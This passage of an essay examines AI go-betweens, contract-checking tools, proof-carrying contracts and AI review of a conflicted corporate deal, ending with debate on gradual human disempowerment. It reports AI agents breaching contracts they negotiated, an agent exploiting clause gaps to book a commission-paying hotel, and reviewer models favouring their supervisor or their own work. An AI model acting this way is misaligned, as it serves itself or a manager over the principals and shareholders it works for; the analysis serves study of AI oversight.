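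If the go-between can change the price, a sceptic could say with some justification that the second stage is just another negotiation, with a better fallback for each side. The two changes are worth $6,500 in total, and to share this equally the go-between would have the chain pay $1,250 more for the machines. If the chain claimed that early delivery was worth only $2,500, each side would already appear to gain $2,000, and the chain would keep the $1,250. A go-between that can't change the price removes most of the temptation to misstate values, but it also can't correct an unfair price.

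Raiffa recognised that someone still has to choose among the deals that both sides prefer to the signed one. He discusses a rule from the mathematician John Nash that picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, which here is the equal split. Other rules pick different deals, so the go-between has some of the discretion that a bank has in defining a fair price.

A neutral procedure also doesn't guarantee equal gains. In *Countering Negotiation Power Asymmetries by Using the Adjusted Winner Algorithm*, Zulauf and Wagner (2023) had people negotiate eight issues between a chocolate maker and a retailer, with four options per issue (65,536 possible agreements). Using an algorithm to look for improvements then greatly improved the overall results, but the side with more power was likely to gain the most.

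### The sale of a web domain

Yang and Nyarko tested an AI go-between in January 2026 with 344 people recruited online. The participants negotiated in pairs over the sale of a fictional web domain that a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small business owner wanted. In the control group, which made up half the design, pairs bargained in the ordinary way and kept whatever deal they reached.

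In the other group, after the deal, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each party separately for three minutes. It had the agreement and the record of the negotiation, but not the confidential instructions describing what each person's character wanted. Participants could reveal as much of those instructions as they liked. A second AI agent read both interviews and wrote a new proposal, which each party privately accepted or rejected.

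Both parties accepted in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. In nine pairs only one accepted, and in one pair neither did. Participants who had the go-between rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 in the control group, a difference of 0.74 points (margin of error 0.38 to 1.11). If the ratings followed bell curves, a random person from the go-between group would be more satisfied than one from the control group about 62% of the time. The go-between group also rated the agreement as fairer, by 0.71 points.

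The go-between proposed the original price in 73 of the 75 pairs and a lower one in the other two. All 75 of its proposals included terms other than price, compared with only 12 of the original agreements. Most of these terms covered when and how the buyer would pay, who would handle the transfer and who would pay the fees. Some added assurances about the domain or required written documents.

### Does acceptance show that both sides gained?

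Yang and Nyarko interpret the 87% as evidence that the AI routinely found deals that made at least one side better off and neither worse off. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show this, because the participants' approval, like any ratifier's, means little unless they would have refused a bad proposal. Nobody tested whether they would by giving them one.

The participants had several reasons to accept whatever the AI wrote. Before the negotiation, the researchers had told them that the AI would look for "win-win improvements". The added terms also carried no risk for them, because there was no domain to transfer, whereas a real seller who promises to hand one over within three days might fail to do so. Participants earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $3 that depended on how good the full agreement was, including its other terms, so they may have seen a more detailed agreement as a better way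 to earn the bonus.

The satisfaction ratings have a similar weakness. People in the control group had no conversation after their deal, so some of the 0.74-point difference may come from an interviewer's attention or from hearing the word "win-win". Yang and Nyarko acknowledge this and suggest giving the control group a comparable conversation and scoring the agreements objectively.

There is some evidence that participants were not simply agreeing to everything. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of the 152 interviews, but only 29 of the 105 people whose views could be classified clearly wanted it. The proposals also dealt with matters that buyers and sellers of real domains have to settle. Many pairs would plausibly have gained, but the experiment doesn't show how many. A direct test would give some pairs a polished proposal that was worse for one side according to its confidential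 instructions. If 80% of those pairs also accepted, the 87% would be little evidence that the original proposals benefited both sides.

### Why earlier software did worse

Earlier programs for improving signed deals had much less success. Rangaswamy and Shell (1997), in *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations*, tested one that asked each negotiator to put numbers on their preferences. It helped during the bargaining, when 29 of 68 pairs using it found a deal that exploited their different priorities, compared with 4 of 34 pairs negotiating face to face or by email. Its post-settlement step did little. According to Yang and Nyarko, 14 pairs reached that step with a deal that could be improved, six reopened the deal and three improved it.

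Gettinger and colleagues found much the same in 2016 with a web-based system called Inspire. Of 163 pairs whose deal could be improved, 52 entered the post-settlement phase and 21 improved their agreement.

Yang and Nyarko blame the design of these systems. The programs relied on preferences stated before the negotiation, and Inspire did not let users revise them afterwards, although people often change their minds while bargaining. The parties also had to resume haggling with each other to get an improvement. A language model can collect each side's current preferences and draft the new terms itself, so each party only has to accept or reject them.

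The new results still can't be compared directly with the old ones. Everyone in Yang and Nyarko's go-between group who reached a deal went on to an interview, while most of the Inspire pairs never entered the second phase. Of the 52 pairs that did, 21 (40%) found an improvement. The earlier researchers also judged improvement by the negotiators' stated preferences, which is a harder test than whether they clicked "accept".

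### People who are not asked

The rule that both sides must accept a proposal protects only the people who can refuse it. Suppose a chief executive has agreed to sell his company for $17 a share and tells the go-between he would like to keep his job. The buyer is happy to keep him and would like a cheaper way out of the deal if markets fall. The go-between proposes both changes, and both accept. The price for shareholders is still $17 a share, but the sale is now less certain.

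In a company sale, therefore, the go-between would need to interview the special committee, and the committee's acceptance would have to count instead of the chief executive's. The go-between would also owe confidentiality to two opponents, so the loyalty of the company that runs it would matter more. Even with these safeguards, it would start from a signed deal, so a controlling shareholder who had already sold the company a building for $10 million too much would have no reason to accept a replacement deal that gave the money back.

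### Checking a contract for contradictions

Long contracts go through many drafts, and clauses that make sense separately may not fit together. Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts*, built a program called ContractCheck to find such conflicts in agreements to buy a company's shares. They give an example in which the sale closes on day 28:

| Clause | Latest day |
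|---|---|
| Buyer reports a breach of warranty within 14 days of closing | 42 |
| Seller puts it right within another 28 days | 70 |
| Otherwise, seller pays damages within another 14 days | 84 |
| All warranty claims expire 42 days after closing | 70 |

The seller could wait until day 71, when the buyer's claim has expired, and never pay the damages. A lawyer might miss this if the last clause were forty pages from the others.

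ContractCheck turns each clause into a logical statement about dates, amounts or ownership. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of statements true together. It can test whether each claim in the contract can be carried out, and whether the contract as a whole can be. If the clauses conflict, it shows which ones. It can also find missing essentials, such as a price.

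For now, people have to translate an existing contract into ContractCheck's standard blocks by hand. If a translator writes "14 days" where the contract has "14 business days", the solver will analyse the wrong deadline. A language model could do the translation, but someone would have to check its work. ContractCheck would also pass a contract that sold a company at half its value, as long as the terms were clear, consistent and workable.

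### Proof-carrying contracts

A consistent contract is of little use if one side breaks it, as AI agents often did with contracts they had negotiated themselves. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a system that blocks a breach before it happens. The parties write their clauses in a formal language. The agent that does the work runs inside a program called the Airlock, and can act on anything the contract protects only through it. For each action:

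1. The agent proposes the action and supplies a proof that the clauses will still hold.
2. The Airlock works out for itself exactly what the agent has to prove, and checks the proof.
3. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the action. If not, nothing happens, and the agent receives an error message and can try again.

In its basic form, the statement that the agent must prove is

$$\text{for every } s':\quad D(i,s,s')\;\Rightarrow\;C(s')$$

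Here $s$ is the current situation and $i$ is the proposed action. $D(i,s,s')$ means that the action could lead to situation $s'$, and $C(s')$ means that every clause holds in $s'$. If the agent can't see everything about the current situation, it must prove the statement for every situation that fits what it can see.

Suppose a clause limits a travel budget to €2,000, of which the agent has spent €900. To book a hotel for €1,000, the agent has to prove that 900 + 1,000 is no more than 2,000. If the hotel might add a fee of up to 5%, the agent has to use €1,050 instead, which is still within the limit. A €1,080 room would fail the check even if the hotel never charged the fee, because the total could reach €2,034.

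Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. The agent finds the proof and the Airlock checks it, so the parties don't need to trust the agent or understand how it works. They do need to trust the proof checker, the rest of the Airlock's software and the Airlock's description of what each action can do. If that description leaves out the hotel's fee, the agent can prove that it is within budget and still overspend.

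Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the system with a family whose AI agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agency's agent may spend €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 by an AI model that both sides chose in advance. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee.

The agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The booking fails because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same 5 because the Airlock keeps the first answer. It then books the Hotel Aurora, rated 8. Later the agent receives a fraudulent message with instructions to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that too. Once the hotels and the visa are in place, the agent proves that the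 job is complete and the Airlock pays the €300 without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

The Airlock blocks the Belvedere only because of its low rating and never detects the commission. If the Belvedere had scored 7 and the Aurora 9, the agent could have booked the Belvedere to earn the commission and still proved that it had complied with every clause. An agent with a conflict of interest can still act on it when the clauses leave it a choice.

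The session is an illustration, not an experiment. Ciliberto and colleagues give computer-checked proofs of the system's guarantees, but leave for later whether agents can find the proofs they need in time and at a reasonable cost.

### A trip that meets every clause

The guarantees cover only what the parties wrote down. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could book a flight to Rome in May and a hotel in Lisbon in June, prove at every step that it had complied, and collect its fee even though the bookings don't make a workable trip. Their own example has a similar gap, because its formula for completing the job requires a hotel for each of the three nights but doesn't specify where the hotels must be.

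They suggest using an AI system to draft the clauses, explain them in plain language and search for outcomes that satisfy the contract but look wrong. This should work well for mistakes that people recognise on sight, such as the family's flight to Rome and hotel in Lisbon. But shareholders shown a possible outcome of a merger might not know whether it was bad.

Clauses that need judgment are harder for a machine to check. The parties can appoint an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and agree to accept its answer as true. But a hotel can write its description to get a favorable answer from the model. In a merger, the parties could add a clause requiring an AI model to find the price fair, and the agent could then prove that the model did. That would show only that the model gave that answer, much as a fairness opinion shows little more than that a bank called the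 price fair.

Reliable enforcement can also hurt people outside the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that it could help parties collude or make threats more credible. For example, two suppliers' agents could bind themselves never to undercut each other, and the Airlock would enforce that contract as reliably as the family's.

### What a machine can settle

Much of the work of approving a deal is answering questions that have definite answers, and a program can do this if people give it accurate information and a correct translation of the terms.

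| Question | Example | Can a machine settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do the deadlines fit together? | Yes |
| Limits | Is the price within the range the board allowed? | Yes |
| Arithmetic | How much will each shareholder receive? | Yes |
| Authority | Did the committee approve the deal before anyone signed it? | Yes, from reliable records |
| Fairness | Is the price high enough? | No |
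| Purpose | Did the principal want this deal? | No |

Many terms have a part that a machine can check and a part that it can't. InterOil's shareholders, for example, were to receive $45 a share plus a capped payment that depended on the size of the gas field. A program can calculate the payment for a field of any size, but it can't determine from the contract how much gas is in the field, or whether shareholders should give up the chance of a larger payment in return for a safe $45.

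A program could likewise check only some of the requirements of Delaware's safe harbor for special committees. It could confirm from the records who sat on the committee, what powers the board gave it and how its members voted, but it could not determine whether a friendship would affect a director's judgment or whether the committee acted in good faith. At Whole Earth, a simple check would have revealed the missing minutes, but complete minutes would not have shown that the price was good.

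People can turn a question of judgment into one a machine can check by choosing a standard, but choosing the standard still takes judgment. A company's board could instruct its AI agent to reject any price below a DCF valuation with 2% long-run growth. For the invented company in the valuation example, a $17 offer passes if the board specifies a 9% discount rate, which gives $15.61 a share, and fails at 8%, which gives $18.25. The agent would apply either rule perfectly, so managers who wanted the sale would only need to persuade the board to choose 9%.

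It is harder to write a rule for checking whether the principal wanted the deal, because people often don't know what they have left out until they see a result. A private interview like Yang and Nyarko's can bring out some of these omissions, such as a deadline that nobody had mentioned. That is practical with one buyer and one seller, but with thousands of shareholders there may be no single answer, because some want cash now while others would keep their shares for years.

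## A contract negotiated by AI agents, taken through approval

The companies, people and figures in this example are invented. Calder Data, a listed company that runs other firms' software, needs electricity and computing capacity for ten years. Owen Pryce owns 60% of Calder and all of Pryce Power, which wants to supply both. Calder's AI agent, instructed to keep the first year's bill low, negotiates with Pryce Power's agent over a weekend. They agree on a contract with 600 linked clauses.

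A committee can approve such a contract without asking the minority shareholders, as in the real Clearway deal, which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler puts at $107 million.

Six hundred clauses form 179,700 pairs, so no director could check how each clause affects the others. Three of them matter here:

- **Price.** Calder pays $97 million in the first year, and the charge then rises by 4% a year.
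- **Reset.** Every three years Calder may reset the price to the market rate, provided it took at least 95% of its reserved capacity in each year since the last reset.
- **Outages.** Calder pays nothing for capacity that Pryce Power fails to deliver, and that capacity counts as not taken.

Each clause looks reasonable by itself, but together they let Pryce Power cancel Calder's right to a reset by shutting down for 19 days in one year. A program that searches for contradictions would pass the contract, because the clauses are consistent with each other.

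An independent supplier would have charged $100 million in the first year, rising by 1% a year. If Calder never gets a reset, the two compare as follows:

| | Pryce Power | Independent supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $97.0 million | $100.0 million |
| Year 3 | $104.9 million | $102.0 million |
| Year 10 | $138.1 million | $109.4 million |
| Ten-year total | $1,164.6 million | $1,046.2 million |

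Calder overpays by $118 million. Pryce bears $71 million of that through his Calder shares, so he gains a net $47 million at the minority shareholders' expense.

### The weak procedure

Calder's board forms a committee of two independent directors with full power to negotiate and reject the deal, as the safe harbor requires. The failures come from the AI reviewer.

Calder's finance chief picks the reviewer, writes its instructions and decides whether to renew its licence. He answers to a board that Pryce elects. He does not need to ask for a favourable answer, since the models that So and Imas tested leaned towards their supervisor's interests without being told to.

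To save money, he has the contract reviewed by the same model that negotiated it. The negotiating agent had read the outage clause as a protection for Calder, which it partly is, and the reviewer reads it the same way. Giving the reviewer more time to think might not help. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning made a model's judgments slightly more accurate but did not reduce its leniency towards its own work, and may have increased it.

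The finance chief asks the reviewer to "evaluate" the contract. The reviewer compares the first year's charge with a published price index, finds a 3% saving and calls the terms reasonable. Nobody has told it to seek another offer or add up ten years of payments. Southern Peru's committee had a similarly narrow task.

The committee then receives one page, which accurately reports the 3% saving and the right to a reset every three years, and recommends approval. The directors vote after half an hour. They have the formal authority, but the reviewer has chosen what they consider. *Behavioural feasible set*, a 2026 paper on AI decision support, applies the distinction between formal and real authority that the economists Aghion and Tirole drew in 1997. It explains that real authority goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative, so a system that frames the options can acquire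 it while managers keep the final signature.

Handing a task over completely can also weaken a committee's position in court. In a case about the 2020 sale of Pattern Energy, a Delaware court found that a shareholder had adequately alleged that the special committee "improperly and completely delegated" drafting the proxy statement to managers with a conflict of interest. A Calder shareholder could make a similar complaint about the one-page approval.

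### Rebuilding the procedure

In the second version, Calder's largest outside shareholders choose two representatives. The representatives select the AI reviewer, write its instructions and decide whether to keep it, and Calder pays.

Delaware law permits this but does little to encourage it. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a charter can give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, so a company whose minority held a separate class could put their representatives on the committee itself. But § 144, which covers conflicted deals, does not treat a director as conflicted merely because the controlling shareholder nominated her. The committee should also formally adopt the representatives' choice of reviewer and have a qualified person present the results, since the legal protection for relying on advice may not cover an AI system's own output.

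The representatives tell the reviewer to estimate the contract's cost over all ten years, compare it with outside offers and refuse the contract if one of those offers is better. A refusal sends the contract back to negotiation unless the committee overrides it with written reasons. The reviewer obtains the independent supplier's offer and refuses the contract because of the 4% annual increase.

It still misses the outage clause, although it comes from a different developer. This is plausible because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and systems built specifically for judging work against set criteria tended to go wrong in the same places. Using each vendor's more advanced version didn't remove the pattern. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no sign that judges favoured answers from their own model family, so even the worry about favouritism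 doesn't always hold.

A human expert finds the problem, but only because she samples situations rather than clauses. She works through 60 situations, such as a fire, a fall in power prices or a sale of the business, and calculates what Calder would owe in each. If one situation in twenty exposes the trap, she has a 95% chance of finding it. If she read 60 clauses at random instead, she would have about a 0.1% chance of including all three relevant ones. Each situation takes her an hour, so at $500 an hour the review costs $30,000.

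The committee returns to Pryce Power with the independent offer. The two sides agree on $99 million a year, rising by 1%, and on counting undelivered capacity as taken. Calder will pay $129 million less over ten years than under the first version. It publishes the refusal, the reasons for it and the changes once it has signed.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Cost | What remains unsolved |
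|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority's representatives choose and instruct the reviewer | Reviewer serves managers or the controlling shareholder | Gujarat audits, though the researchers tested several changes together; So and Imas on reporting lines | Representatives' pay, slower start | Representatives may have conflicts too |
| Reviewer can refuse and compare alternatives | Narrow task | Southern Peru; weak evidence from buyout prices | Weeks spent seeking offers, risk of losing the deal | There may be no real alternative |
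| Different model | Favouring its own work, shared mistakes | Laboratory tests, with mixed results | Second licence and testing | Different models still share errors |
| Human expert checks samples | Mistakes that both models make | No direct test on contracts | $30,000 here | She tests only what she thinks of |
| Recorded and published refusals | Hidden refusals, shopping for approval | Higher premiums after negative Australian reports | Reveals some of the company's bargaining position | Managers can test drafts unofficially first |
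| Approvals scored against outcomes | Leniency that nobody has measured | Re-checks in Gujarat, as part of the same package | Years of record-keeping | Few and noisy results |

Scores take a long time to become useful. In the earlier example, 12% of the strict ratifier's approvals were unfair deals, compared with 28% of the lenient one's. After ten scored approvals, the lenient ratifier would have a 44% chance of showing two unfair deals or fewer, so many lenient ratifiers would look strict. Luck can also distort the scores. If market prices rose by 6% a year, even Calder's original contract would look like a bargain, so the scorer should compare the terms with offers available when Calder signed. A contract that the ratifier refused usually has no outcome to score.

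The safeguards pay for themselves here because the contract in this example has a large flaw. If the procedure cost $3 million, the minority would bear $1.2 million of it and would gain on average if it prevented a $47 million loss in more than about one contract in forty. For a contract a hundredth of the size, the same procedure would cost the minority more than it could save them.

### Who answers for a bad approval

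Suppose Calder used the weak procedure. In the second year Pryce Power has a 20-day outage, and at the end of the third year it refuses to reset the price. A minority shareholder sues on Calder's behalf.

Pryce is the obvious person to sue because he has the money. His safe harbor depends partly on whether the committee knew the material facts. He would argue that its members knew them because they had the entire contract. The shareholder would answer that having all 600 clauses did not mean they knew what three of them do together. If the safe harbor does not apply and the deal was unfair, the Delaware Code still protects a controlling shareholder from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or an improper personal benefit.

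The committee's members face less risk, especially if Calder's charter waives damages for carelessness. On the related duty to oversee a company, law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that directors need not understand a model's internal workings, but must make a good-faith effort to validate the system and revisit their reliance on it. Missing a danger that the system never flagged is not bad faith, but continuing to use a system after learning that it misses dangers might be.

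By that reasoning, Calder's directors are safer the first time the reviewer fails than the second. A cautious board therefore has a reason not to score past approvals, because a record of errors could become evidence against it. By contrast, Montagnani and Passador (2026) think court deference becomes harder to justify when directors neither understand nor seriously question the systems they use. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis reported in May 2026, in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim based on AI risk.

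Even directors who lose a lawsuit may not pay personally. When someone sues on the company's behalf, Delaware law lets the company cover a director's legal costs but not the damages. The company can buy insurance to cover the damages. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* describes company indemnities and insurance as directors' usual protection.

The developer's position is less clear. Mojica (2026) argues in *AI In The C-Suite* that Delaware law has no clear mechanism for deciding whether the board, managers, vendors or designers are liable when a decision made with AI goes wrong. Lange would assign duties to whoever has control, and have the parties share those duties when several have control. Under this rule, the finance chief would answer for the instructions and the developer for the training. This is a useful way to divide responsibility, but it is an ethical argument, and a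 developer's contract may limit what the developer owes.

Adding a person at the end does not solve the problem either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who handles 300 AI proposals in an eight-hour day, which leaves 96 seconds for each. It argues, based on European and Indian data protection law, that the organisation remains responsible even when she approves a proposal. It borrows Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone placed to take the blame for a failure without the authority or information to prevent it. Calder's committee lacked the information but had the authority to demand it, so its members have a weaker excuse.

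The rebuilt procedure can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. The representatives answer for the instructions, the developer for any undisclosed change to the model, the expert for the calculations she signed, and the committee for the decision. The developer will charge more for accepting liability. If everyone does their job and still misses a flaw, Calder's shareholders bear the loss.

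### Whether people are still parties to the deal

The contract binds Calder under either procedure. What people dispute is whether consent given through so many delegates is more than a formality.

One side sees nothing unusual in a contract negotiated by AI agents, since shareholders already act through directors, who rely on bankers and lawyers. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that an authorised delegate needs no right of its own, because the principal is using it to exercise a right she already has. *Delegation Rights* (2026) sets conditions for AI agents that use people's online accounts: the user can revoke the authority, its scope is limited, and the user remains the contracting party. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls the record of what an agent may do its mandate, and counts a thermostat's setting as a minimal one. A homeowner who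 sets the thermostat still controls her heating, even though she doesn't watch the boiler. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), deferring to an AI system is not disempowering in itself.

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of a principal, offers a standard for how much the principal must know. According to DeMott's *Ratification*, consent given in advance can be very general, though consent to an agent's self-dealing must at least specify the type of transaction. A principal who approves an unauthorised act afterwards must know all the material facts. *Ratification*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* applies much the same principle to shareholders.

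These rules were written for people. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a legal agent agrees to act under the principal's control, whereas software does not. The rules still help in Calder's case. Its directors needed to know that the charge rises by 4% a year, that Pryce Power can cancel the reset and that nobody had asked another supplier. They did not need to know all 600 clauses, and these three facts would have fitted on the single page they received.

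On the other side, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over institutions without any AI system seizing power. In its account, companies that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that don't. Formal procedures survive but matter less, and people reviewing an AI system's decisions may depend on more AI to do it, which adds another layer of delegation.

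*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes how this could happen in a chain of agents. Each agent has a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions it follows without question, so a small misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain. At Calder, the board wanted cheap power, the finance chief turned that into a low first-year bill, the negotiating agent obtained one, and the reviewer confirmed it. Each did roughly what it was told, but only Pryce wanted the result.

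Critics have reasons to resist the larger conclusion. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that reasonable delegations could add up to a loss of influence, but reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people also have no realistic way to regain it. Calder's shareholders can still sue, sell their shares or campaign for better directors, so one bad contract can illustrate only the early steps of Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

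The weak procedure fails even by the standards of those who defend delegation. The minority did not set the reviewer's mandate and could not dismiss it, because Pryce's 60% lets him elect and usually remove the directors. Dismissing the reviewer would also have come too late, since that would not cancel the ten-year contract. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on irreversible actions, and the defenders' conditions need a similar requirement that the principal have a real chance to object before the commitment becomes binding.

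The rebuilt procedure meets that test, because the representatives' instructions led to a refusal that changed the contract. A sceptic could reply that the representatives saw only the offers and calculations the reviewer showed them. They can check the procedure by changing what they ask for. If they say they would pay more for a five-year contract, they should get a different contract back. They can also slip in a contract with a known trap, which someone should refuse. If neither happens, their consent is mostly formal.

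This is harder to sustain when there are many contracts. If Calder's agents negotiated 400 a year and an expert spent 60 hours on each, Calder would need about 13 full-time experts, and a competitor that skipped the checks would save those salaries. Calder could reserve the expert for its ten largest contracts, but then the other 390 would be checked only by AI systems that may share the same blind spots. Kulveit and colleagues include AI systems that faithfully advocate for people's interests among their proposed remedies. But they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value people give up to keep a limit, the stronger their incentive to get around it. Calder's managers would feel that incentive every year the expert found nothing wrong.
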